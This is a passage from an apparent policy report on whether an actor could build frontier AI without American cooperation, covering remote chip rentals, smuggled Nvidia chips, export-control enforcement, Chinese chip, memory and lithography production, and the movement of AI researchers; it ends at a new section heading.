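The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reaches similar proportions. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row* that the institute estimates remote access could supply a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the underlying figures as 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027. The institute published these estimates while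 urging Washington to restrict foreign rentals, so the 2027 forecast probably assumes no rule like the one BIS issued in November.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Published range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful H20 imports, 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | None | Epoch AI, from purchases of almost $18 billion |
| Diverted chips, to end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI, from known cases and Chinese resellers |
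| All lawful imports and Chinese-made chips, to end of 2025 | About 1.2 million | None | Implied by Epoch AI's comparison with known diversion |
| Rented abroad, 2026 | 1–1.2 million | None | Models by the Institute for Progress and ChinaTalk |
| Total, April 2026 | 2.7–2.8 million | None | ChinaTalk, from supply and from demand |
| Total, later in 2026 | 4.6 million | None | Institute for Progress, all sources |

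The rows can't be added together because they cover different dates and partly overlap. If 1.2 million rented chips are a fifth of the total, ChinaTalk's newer model implies about 6 million, well above the institute's 4.6 million. Rented capacity has probably been worth at least as much to China recently as diverted chips, and the total appears uncertain by at least a factor of about one and a half.

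Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a social media post that the latest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia isn't allowed to sell those chips in China, so if he is right, the companies must have rented or smuggled them, though his post doesn't show which.

The effects of the November rule may soon give a better answer. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes Reuters' sources as saying the rule could push the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot says the time between the company's major releases might grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Companies that expect to lose their suppliers have a reason to exaggerate, but delays this long would suggest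 that diverted chips can't easily replace rented ones.

### What diversion costs the buyer

Diverted chips sell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, though one broker sold $180 million worth of servers for $230 million, a premium of 28%. In two of the cases Epoch AI lists, H100s were normally worth about $25,000 each. At that price, 160,000 would cost $4 billion through normal channels and $6–8 billion on the Chinese market. The extra money might stop a small company, but a government that wants a frontier system can afford it.

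Buyers also lose the manufacturer's help. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, which it calls "a losing proposition". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the lack of support is a real problem because chips and cables fail regularly in a large cluster and each failure can halt a training run. Buyers can still get some repairs elsewhere. Reuters reported in July 2025 that small companies in Shenzhen had built a business repairing banned Nvidia chips.

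Limited supply is harder to overcome with money. One seller told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. At 300 chips an order, a cluster of 160,000 would take more than 500 orders. Buyers would also compete for the same chips, and prosecutions could shut down a supplier before a buyer had enough.

A buyer who accepts whatever is available also ends up with several generations of hardware. In a large training run the chips repeatedly exchange results, so the slow ones delay the fast ones unless engineers give the slow ones less work. Separate small clusters are still useful for experiments, serving users or training modest models. An estimate of 660,000 diverted chips therefore doesn't mean that any Chinese developer could have trained four Grok 4s.

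These difficulties are smaller for a buyer with access to a major supplier. The Super Micro indictment describes whole servers in very large quantities, and *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction. A few well-connected companies may therefore have assembled clusters of tens of thousands of matching chips. Renting would still have been easier, because data centres abroad offer large clusters that are already installed and supported by the manufacturer.

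### Who enforces the controls

BIS's budget for the 2025 fiscal year was about $191 million, which had to cover far more than AI chips. The orders in the Super Micro case were worth thirteen times as much. CNAS has reported that one American export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since increased the budget, but BIS estimates that the November rule will add about a hundred licence applications a year.

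The Commerce Department says its penalties in export control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. Penalties may deter suppliers, but they often come late. The Megaspeed investigation has been open since 2024, and Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on Super Micro's shipments and the indictment. AI chips are most useful in their first few years, so a buyer may have finished with them before a court reaches a verdict.

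### Checking where a chip is

Supporters of tighter enforcement want chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out China.

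A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can't look closer unless somebody extracts its key. The check would let BIS concentrate its few inspectors on chips that don't respond. A missing response proves little by itself, since the chip might be broken, in storage or deliberately cut off from outside networks.

Nvidia opposes laws that would require such functions in its hardware. In August 2025 its security chief, David Reber, argued that back doors and remote "kill switches" would create permanent weaknesses for hackers to exploit and damage trust in American technology. His concern about trust has some basis, because China's internet regulator cited American proposals for tracking when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. But a location check need not be able to switch a chip off, so his argument against kill switches only partly applies to it.

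Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, which also weakens any claim that the check is impractical. The software relies partly on the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers. A voluntary tool won't catch customers who intend to divert chips. Making it compulsory would mostly affect future sales and leave China with the chips it already has. It also wouldn't affect rentals, since a chip in Malaysia can be rented remotely while staying where its owner says it is.

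## Can the actor make its own chips?

An actor that made its own AI chips would no longer depend on export licences, smugglers or foreign data centres. It would still need specialised machines, memory and software, and several of these have at most three main suppliers worldwide. China is the only actor outside the American supply chain that produces AI chips in large numbers, so most of the evidence comes from there.

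### The production chain

Engineers use design software to lay out an accelerator's tens of billions of transistors. A lithography machine projects the pattern onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, while other machines deposit material, etch it away and check the result. The factory then tests the dies (the rectangles of circuitry on the wafer) and discards the faulty ones. A packaging plant joins the good dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made at a different factory.

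| Step | Main suppliers | Chinese supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Empyrean, for part of the work |
| Lithography with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands) | None |
| Older immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon (Japan) | First machines in 2026 |
| Etching, deposition and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC |
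| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | SMIC, some generations behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, in small volumes |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Several, including JCET |

Some chipmaking tools with few suppliers are easier to replace than others. American design software dominates the market, but Huawei still releases new chips despite being on the US Entity List since 2019. Its engineers can keep using old versions of the software and write some replacements. A lithography machine is much harder to copy, and it needs spare parts and regular maintenance.

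### Printing fine circuits with older machines

Shorter wavelengths of light can draw finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that make advanced chips use 193 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely smooth mirrors. It produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin thousands of times a second. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it sell any to China since 2019.

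A factory without EUV can split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and expose them one after another. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders estimate the yield (the share of usable chips on a wafer) at about 40% with this approach, compared with the usual 80%.

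The difference in quality is larger than the difference in yield. In the simplest model, defects fall randomly on the wafer and any one of them ruins a chip, so the yield is e^(−d), where d is the average number of defects per chip. A yield of 80% means d is about 0.22, and a yield of 40% means it is about 0.92, roughly four times as high. Defects reduce yield most for large chips, because doubling a chip's area doubles d, which would cut a 40% yield to 16%.

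Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator combines two dies of about 660 square millimetres each. A standard wafer holds roughly 80 such dies, so a 40% yield gives 32 working dies, enough for 16 accelerators. On paper, a 910C does about 0.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the 160,000 H100s needed for the Grok 4 run correspond to 200,000 910Cs, or about 12,500 wafers. An 80% yield would halve the number of wafers. The extra exposures also keep each wafer in the lithography machines for longer.

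Older lithography can't fully explain SMIC's low yields. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and sold them in large volumes. ("7-nanometre" names a generation of processes, not the size of anything on the chip.) TSMC also had more experience and unrestricted access to other companies' tools. SMIC could therefore improve its yields without EUV, but would find it much harder to make the denser chips that TSMC now makes for Nvidia.

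China's chipmakers may already be close to that limit. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that they "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor found that SMIC's newest process, N+3, is still in the 7-nanometre class (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). N+3 packs transistors more densely than before but remains well behind foreign processes in energy efficiency.

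Huawei claims to have a way around the limit. It says a design method called LogicFolding raised the transistor density of its latest phone chips by 53.5%, according to *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The method may be harder to use in an accelerator, which is much larger than a phone chip and produces far more heat. Huawei plans to use what appears to be the same approach in its Ascend chips in 2028.

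### Memory may be scarcer than processors

HBM consists of stacked memory dies with thousands of tiny vertical connections running through them. A fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If an eight-layer stack has a 70% yield and all losses come from stacking, each layer succeeds about 96% of the time. If that rate falls to 84%, the stack's yield falls to 25%.

The Chinese memory maker CXMT is going ahead with limited production of HBM3E, an advanced generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory from elsewhere. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites two people familiar with the matter, who put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's version performed more like the South Korean company's previous generation. The United States restricted exports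 of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, and Chinese buyers who use unofficial channels can pay several times the normal price.

Each 910C has eight stacks of an older type of HBM. At that ratio, the 200,000 accelerators in the earlier example would need 1.6 million good stacks, and a factory with a 25% yield would have to build 6.4 million to get them. Newer stacks hold more data, so a chip designed for HBM3E could use fewer. Still, memory could limit production even when SMIC has more than enough processors.

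Estimates of CXMT's lag vary because people measure different things. SK Hynix and Samsung began selling HBM3E in 2024, two years before CXMT's first small batches. People familiar with the company put the lag at three to five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. The longer estimate makes sense if it includes the time to reach good yields and large volumes. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that CXMT could reach mass production in 2027, but the three leading suppliers already mass-produce the next generation, HBM4.

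CXMT does have money and experience with ordinary memory (DRAM). It raised $8.6 billion in its July 2026 stock market listing. Reuters puts CXMT's share of worldwide DRAM revenue in the second quarter at 10%, while Asianet Newsable puts it at 7%, and both credit the same research firm. Either figure would make CXMT the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei doesn't publish its total output of Ascend chips, and outside estimates differ. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025.

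Part of the difference may come from dies that SMIC didn't make. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries. That would be enough for about a million 910Cs before losses. An estimate based on SMIC's capacity leaves these out, while a count of finished accelerators includes them. Some estimates also count dies rather than accelerators, which doubles the number for the 910C. Kessler was defending the controls when he gave his figure, so he had a reason to prefer a low one.

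Deployments give a rough check. Huawei said at its September 2026 conference that customers had installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A super-node links many chips so tightly that they can work as one computer. The standard version has up to 384 chips, so 1,000 full-size super-nodes would contain 384,000, equal on paper to about 300,000 H100s. The total for 1,000 super-nodes could be lower, because some may be smaller, but this figure leaves out Ascend chips in ordinary servers.

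Demand for Chinese AI chips exceeds supply, whatever the exact output is. Inc. Russia (2026), a Russian business news site, reports that Huawei raised the price of its newer Ascend 950DT by 60% and blamed a component shortage. Reuters found price increases of 20–50% at Huawei and three smaller Chinese designers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, think SMIC's limited production is a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips, whereas Reuters' sources emphasise memory. Both shortages are real. To tell which is worse, an assessor would need to know how many finished dies are waiting for memory.

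SMIC is China's only chip manufacturer in the 7-nanometre class. It ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). That figure covers all its plants, most of which make older kinds of chip. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe industry-wide capacity shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Global Times).

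### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, puts the 910C at 60–70% of an H100's performance in running language models, and at about a seventh of the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's current B300. The second comparison seems to describe a different chip, because the 910C has no 4-bit mode and the 4-bit speed Huawei announced in 2025 for the Ascend 950 is about a seventh of the B300's. Hart's article is a weak source, so these ratios are approximate.

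Huawei accepts that its chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says they now outsell Nvidia's in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that he gave no sales figures. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, and says it will soon be able to link as many as 100,000 in one cluster. China has the extra electricity this requires, but not enough processors and memory.

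DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. By Huawei's specifications, each has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they would equal roughly 80,000 H100s. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about six months on these chips if they reached the same utilisation.

Huawei expects each new Ascend generation to be about twice as fast as the one before, with the 960 due in early 2027, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. If the training compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year, Huawei would also have to make about two and a half times as many chips each year as the year before to keep pace.

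### Which models have been trained on Chinese chips

Developers find it easier to run finished models on Huawei's Ascend chips than to train new ones. Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so a team that switches chips has to rewrite and test many low-level routines. A small numerical error that hardly matters when a model answers a question can ruin a training run after weeks of work. Huawei wants its chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

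Huawei's own models are the best-documented cases. In April 2025 the company reported that it had trained Pangu Ultra, with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 10^25 FLOP, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used but only a fiftieth of what Grok 4 used. A month later Huawei described Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model developed on about 6,000 Ascend chips. It reported 30% utilisation and performance comparable to R1's. That utilisation is within the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese companies using Nvidia's H800, so software for Ascend chips can work well when Huawei's engineers write it.

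Other developers have reported more limited progress. Ant Group said in March 2025 that training its Ling models on cheaper hardware, which Bloomberg reported included Chinese chips, had cut the cost by about a fifth. Zhipu says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026, entirely on Ascend chips. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, failed repeatedly even with Huawei engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia for training.

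That division of work seems to have lasted. In September 2026 Inc. Russia reported that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still trained on Nvidia chips and used Chinese ones mainly for inference. DeepSeek's Inner Mongolia project could change this, but an order for 160,000 chips would also make sense for inference alone. The Pangu models show that training at about 10^25 FLOP is possible on chips designed in China, but some of the Ascend dies of that period came from TSMC, so the models aren't proof that China can make such chips alone.

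### Progress on Chinese lithography machines

Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines and is moving towards limited commercial use. The machines would help SMIC expand even if ASML stopped selling to China, provided they are reliable enough for continuous production, but they would not give SMIC EUV lithography.

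In autumn 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex displayed a prototype EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts. It kept the light off at the fair, so outsiders couldn't check the claim. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company seems to measure the power where the light is created, whereas ASML measures what is left after the mirrors have collected and focused it. ASML's early machines had about 11 watts by that stricter measure in 2012, and ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. At the same pace, Langdao would reach that power in 2032 or 2033, and it would still need the rest of the machine.

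Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University says China announced an advanced DUV machine some years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. However, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a complete prototype that generated EUV light, though it had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

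These forecasts may be about different milestones. A machine that makes a few working chips in 2030 would still be far from one that a commercial factory would buy. China can't import EUV machines, so it might subsidise and use its own even if it is slow and breaks down often. Output would be small at first, so the chips would probably contribute little to a training run before the early 2030s.

### Who controls the tools

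The United States began restricting exports of chipmaking tools to China in 2019, three years before its first broad controls on AI chips, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*. American companies lead in etching, deposition and inspection, but if only they faced controls, Chinese factories could buy from Dutch and Japanese competitors. The United States therefore persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to add controls. In 2023 the Netherlands extended its restrictions to ASML's best DUV machines, and Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

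Chinese companies bought large amounts of chipmaking equipment while they could. China accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times cites one estimate that Chinese factories have more than doubled their stock of DUV machines since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. DUV machines can't print features as small as EUV machines can, but a factory with enough of them can increase its output despite low yields.

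The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would cover most of the remaining DUV machines. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the US government would have 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, to persuade allies to adopt matching controls. If they refused and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict their companies' equipment. Repairs and software updates for machines at designated Chinese factories would also need licences, which Commerce would normally refuse.

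The Dutch foreign minister has said his government is trying to stop the bill. ASML still expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1% in 2025. The bill would also have effects well beyond AI, because China uses DUV machines to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics.

### Why a middle power can't do this alone

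The Netherlands has ASML, which makes lithography machines, but no factory for advanced processors or memory. South Korea makes both, but depends on ASML's machines and American design software. Japan is strong in chipmaking tools and chemicals, and its state-backed company Rapidus aims to make 2-nanometre chips from 2027, using ASML's machines and a process from the American company IBM. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game* for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, concludes that no state outside the United States and China could secure independent access to every layer of the AI supply chain, however much it spent.

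A coalition could cover more steps, especially if it included South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. It would still depend on American companies for design software and several kinds of tool, and ASML's EUV machines contain an American light source. Replacing these would probably take longer than the four years in Leicht's budget. Members could bargain by threatening to withhold their own parts of the supply chain, but this would not by itself let them make chips.

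Huawei isn't yet a large-scale alternative supplier. Xu says the company doesn't plan to export AI chips in bulk because it can't meet demand at home, though some countries with urgent needs may get limited quantities. Russia's and North Korea's chip industries are generations behind SMIC, so both would have to compete for those exports. A group without a state has no realistic way to make advanced chips.

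### Do the controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing tools. Some evidence supports his view. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead. A ban on servicing could even let a Chinese competitor acquire their technology by hiring ASML's local staff and taking the machines apart.

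The reply is that China wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, which Egan puts at close to $100 billion in total. Global Times quotes observers who call the move to domestic chips irreversible whether the United States tightens its controls or relaxes them. As a state newspaper, it has a reason to print this, but Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying the H20, which fits the claim. If China will replace foreign suppliers anyway, selling it chipmaking tools mainly helps it make more chips in the meantime.

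Part of the disagreement disappears because controls on chips and controls on chipmaking tools have different effects. Controls on Nvidia's chips send customers to Huawei, whose revenue can then pay for better designs. But SMIC and CXMT can't meet the demand they already have, so in the short run extra customers raise prices more than output. Controls on tools limit how fast that output can grow. Banning the chips while allowing the tools gives Huawei both the customers and the means to supply them, which is roughly what happened when Chinese factories were buying DUV machines in 2023 and 2024.

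Both sides could also be right about different periods. Tool controls might leave China with fewer accelerators in 2028 but lead it to complete its own supply chain in 2035 instead of 2040. An assessor concerned with the next few years should then give more weight to the lost output, and one planning for decades should worry more about the new competitor.

Sales data broken down by type of machine would help to settle the question. If controls hasten self-sufficiency, Chinese toolmakers should have gained market share fastest in the types that foreigners may no longer sell. Bernstein's overall figure combines these with the types still on sale. Chinese demand for the H200 would also be informative, now that the United States allows some sales. If Chinese companies buy many H200s and Huawei's orders fall, the earlier ban was helping Huawei. If Beijing keeps them from buying, Chinese policy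 explains more of Huawei's growth. And if the MATCH Act passes, the output of SMIC's existing DUV machines will show how much China still depends on ASML's engineers. A lasting fall in output would support the view that tools limit the pace, while a recovery within months would suggest that Chinese companies had already learned to maintain the machines themselves.

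## Does the actor have the people and the know-how?

An actor with enough chips still needs people who can build a frontier model. Developers publish the designs of many models, but much of what makes a large project work is tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and rarely write down. Without the developers' cooperation, an actor can hire people who already have this knowledge, let its own staff learn by trial and error, or copy some of the results by training on the outputs of other companies' models.

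### What the published papers leave out

Large clusters break down often. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected failures interrupted its Llama 3 training run 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 160,000 chips would have a failure about every 19 minutes, and the 1,536 chips behind South Korea's A.X K1 would have one about every 33 hours.

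Meta's engineers kept the cluster doing useful training more than 90% of the time, so each failure interrupted training for about 20 minutes at most. The same delay on a cluster of 160,000 chips would waste roughly half its time. A team running a cluster that size therefore has to find the faulty part, work around it and resume the run much faster. Meta described some of its tools for this, but engineers mostly learn how to do it by running very large clusters, and few organisations own one.

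Developers also say little about their data. A data recipe specifies which sources to use, how strictly to filter them, how to mix them and when in training to use the best material. Meta and DeepSeek describe their models' architecture in detail but don't release the text they trained on. A newcomer can test recipes on small models, but the best mixture for a small model isn't always the best for a large one.

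Judging which experiments are worth the computing power is the hardest skill to write down. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and much of the rest went on experiments. If a newcomer needed twice as much computing for everything except the final run to learn the same things, its total would nearly double (0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.9). Leicht calls skill at choosing experiments "research taste" and thinks good researchers choose an employer largely by whether its leaders have it.

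### How many people have these skills

There appears to be no public count of people who have helped to train a frontier model, but Leicht's plan for a middle-power project suggests how many such a project would need. It calls for about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff. Leicht thinks most of the engineers should be former employees of leading laboratories. He estimates that a frontier developer has several thousand staff, so the project would have to recruit the equivalent of a large part of one company.

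There are far more AI specialists in general. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* uses data from Zeki, a company that tracks people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models. Zeki's 2025 data include 220,520 of them in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in Britain and 31,450 in Canada. Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely to found a coalition. Canada, Australia and the eight EU countries in the data together have about 166,000, or three-quarters of the American total.

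A coalition would therefore have plenty of AI specialists but few who have worked on a frontier model. Zeki's count can't distinguish between them, because a specialist in medical images counts the same as an engineer who has run 100,000 chips.

### Has the flow to the United States fallen by 89%?

According to Stanford HAI, 89% fewer AI researchers and developers move to the United States than in 2017, and the number fell by 80% in the last year. Fortune (2026) repeated the claim and added that more researchers still enter the country than leave it.

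The chart behind the claim shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which can fall sharply even if arrivals stay the same. If 1,000 people arrive and 800 leave in one year, and 1,000 arrive and 978 leave in a later year, net flow has fallen by 89%. The data therefore support a large fall in the American net gain, but not the claim about how many people moved there.

The flows are also small compared with the workforce. The American net inflow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures seem to be monthly averages, because the values for the other countries are all multiples of one-twelfth. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people in 2022 and about 310 in 2025, compared with the 220,520 who worked there.

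Part of the latest fall may disappear as later data come in. Zeki relies on public career profiles, which people often update months after they move. Until they do, Zeki assumes they still live at their last known residence, according to Stanford HAI. The missing moves lower the counts of both arrivals and departures in the most recent year, which pulls the net flow towards zero. The data also leave out people in China, so they may miss much of the movement between China and the United States.

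The researchers have not clearly gone to middle powers either. Canada had a strong inflow around 2020 but was losing about seven people a month by 2025, and Germany was losing two or three. Saudi Arabia gained about three a month.

The best researchers may be less mobile than these totals suggest. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up on 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still in the United States.

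### A team trained mostly at home

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a country can train most of its own team. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five main papers, and could do so with confidence for 201 of them. According to a summary from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, 171 of the 201 then worked at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones. Only 49 had held a research position in the United States, and Zegart and Johnston found that most of those had stayed for just one year.

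An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven DeepSeek papers with 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model of the time on several tests, so a frontier-class team does not need to consist mainly of people trained in America.

DeepSeek may still need some people with experience abroad. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them have purely Chinese careers. Unless many of the other 21 have unknown histories, these core researchers were more likely than the rest of DeepSeek's staff to have spent time abroad. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are also the most cited group.

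The study can't show what those people learned abroad, because it takes affiliations from published work and many employees of leading laboratories publish little. Citations are no better as a measure of experience. The median citation count for DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year, but much of that increase probably reflects the fame of DeepSeek's own papers.

The study is also weaker evidence about migration than the Hoover Institution suggests, because a sample drawn from the staff of a Chinese company will mostly contain people who went to China. Hoover reports that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China and treats this as an American failure to keep researchers. Carnegie started with people in the United States and found the opposite.

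DeepSeek's success is therefore encouraging evidence for a country with a very large supply of engineers, strong technical universities and several AI companies that compete to train them. It's weaker evidence for a small country, or for North Korea, whose researchers have much less contact with colleagues elsewhere.

### Hiring from the leading laboratories

Leicht thinks hiring is the main way for a newcomer to get know-how legally, and calls it "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Researchers who change jobs take their general skills and their memory of what worked, so few methods stay secret for long. They cannot legally take documents or specific trade secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China.

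Several companies have grown out of such moves. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and two years later it trained Grok 4. The founders of France's Mistral came from Google DeepMind and Meta, but the company has remained well behind the frontier. It had far fewer chips than xAI, which probably explains much of the difference between them. Meta had chips and money, but Leicht notes that its laboratory was still struggling after offering some of the highest salaries in the industry.

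Chinese companies can hire this way too. In 2025 ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui from Google, and Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI.

Leicht expects hiring to become less useful, partly because laboratories now divide their secrets among separate teams. There is some evidence for this. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted new methods to small groups of employees after DeepSeek's rise. A researcher who knows only one part of a project is less valuable to a competitor, which then has to hire someone from every team. Leicht also thinks researchers will need to exchange less information as AI systems do more of the laboratories' work, so a departing employee will know less about how it was done.

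Nobody seems to have measured whether job moves have become less useful for spreading methods. Competitors matched o1 within months of its release, which suggests that methods still spread quickly, but those competitors could also have learned from using the model. The time they took to catch up would be easier to interpret for a model that its developer never sold, since outsiders would have to rely on published work and former employees.

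### What governments can do about researchers

Governments can make hiring easier by changing immigration rules. Leicht's plan includes fast-tracked visas. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. The following month China introduced a visa that young scientists and engineers can get without an invitation from an employer. Neither change was specific to AI, but both make it easier for a competitor of the United States to attract people early in their careers.

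The host government can also restrict what foreigners work on. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export to that person's country. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models briefly applied to the company's own foreign staff. A permanent rule like this would keep some knowledge from leaving, but it would also give experienced researchers a reason to work elsewhere, which would help a coalition trying to recruit them.

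The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of the Chinese founders of Manus, a Singapore-based company that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while it reviewed Meta's agreement to buy the company. The government prohibited the deal in April.

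Blocking the acquisition of a company doesn't necessarily stop its employees from moving. In 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI and paid to license its technology without buying the company. If the employees are abroad, their home government has to rely on persuasion or on pressure it can apply at home.

Non-compete terms stop employees from joining a competitor for some time, but whether they can be enforced depends heavily on where people work. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, makes nearly all of them void. Chinese law allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them in Britain to keep some staff away from competitors for as long as a year. A one-year delay would take up half of the two years in which Leicht hopes to deploy a frontier model, and the employee's knowledge would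 be a year older.

Security vetting mostly slows the actor that does it. A government that wants to keep its project's methods secret has to vet the staff, and clearances can take months and exclude many foreigners. The US government would have this problem if it tried to build a model without the leading developers, because many of the researchers it would want were born abroad.

### Working without the best AI agents

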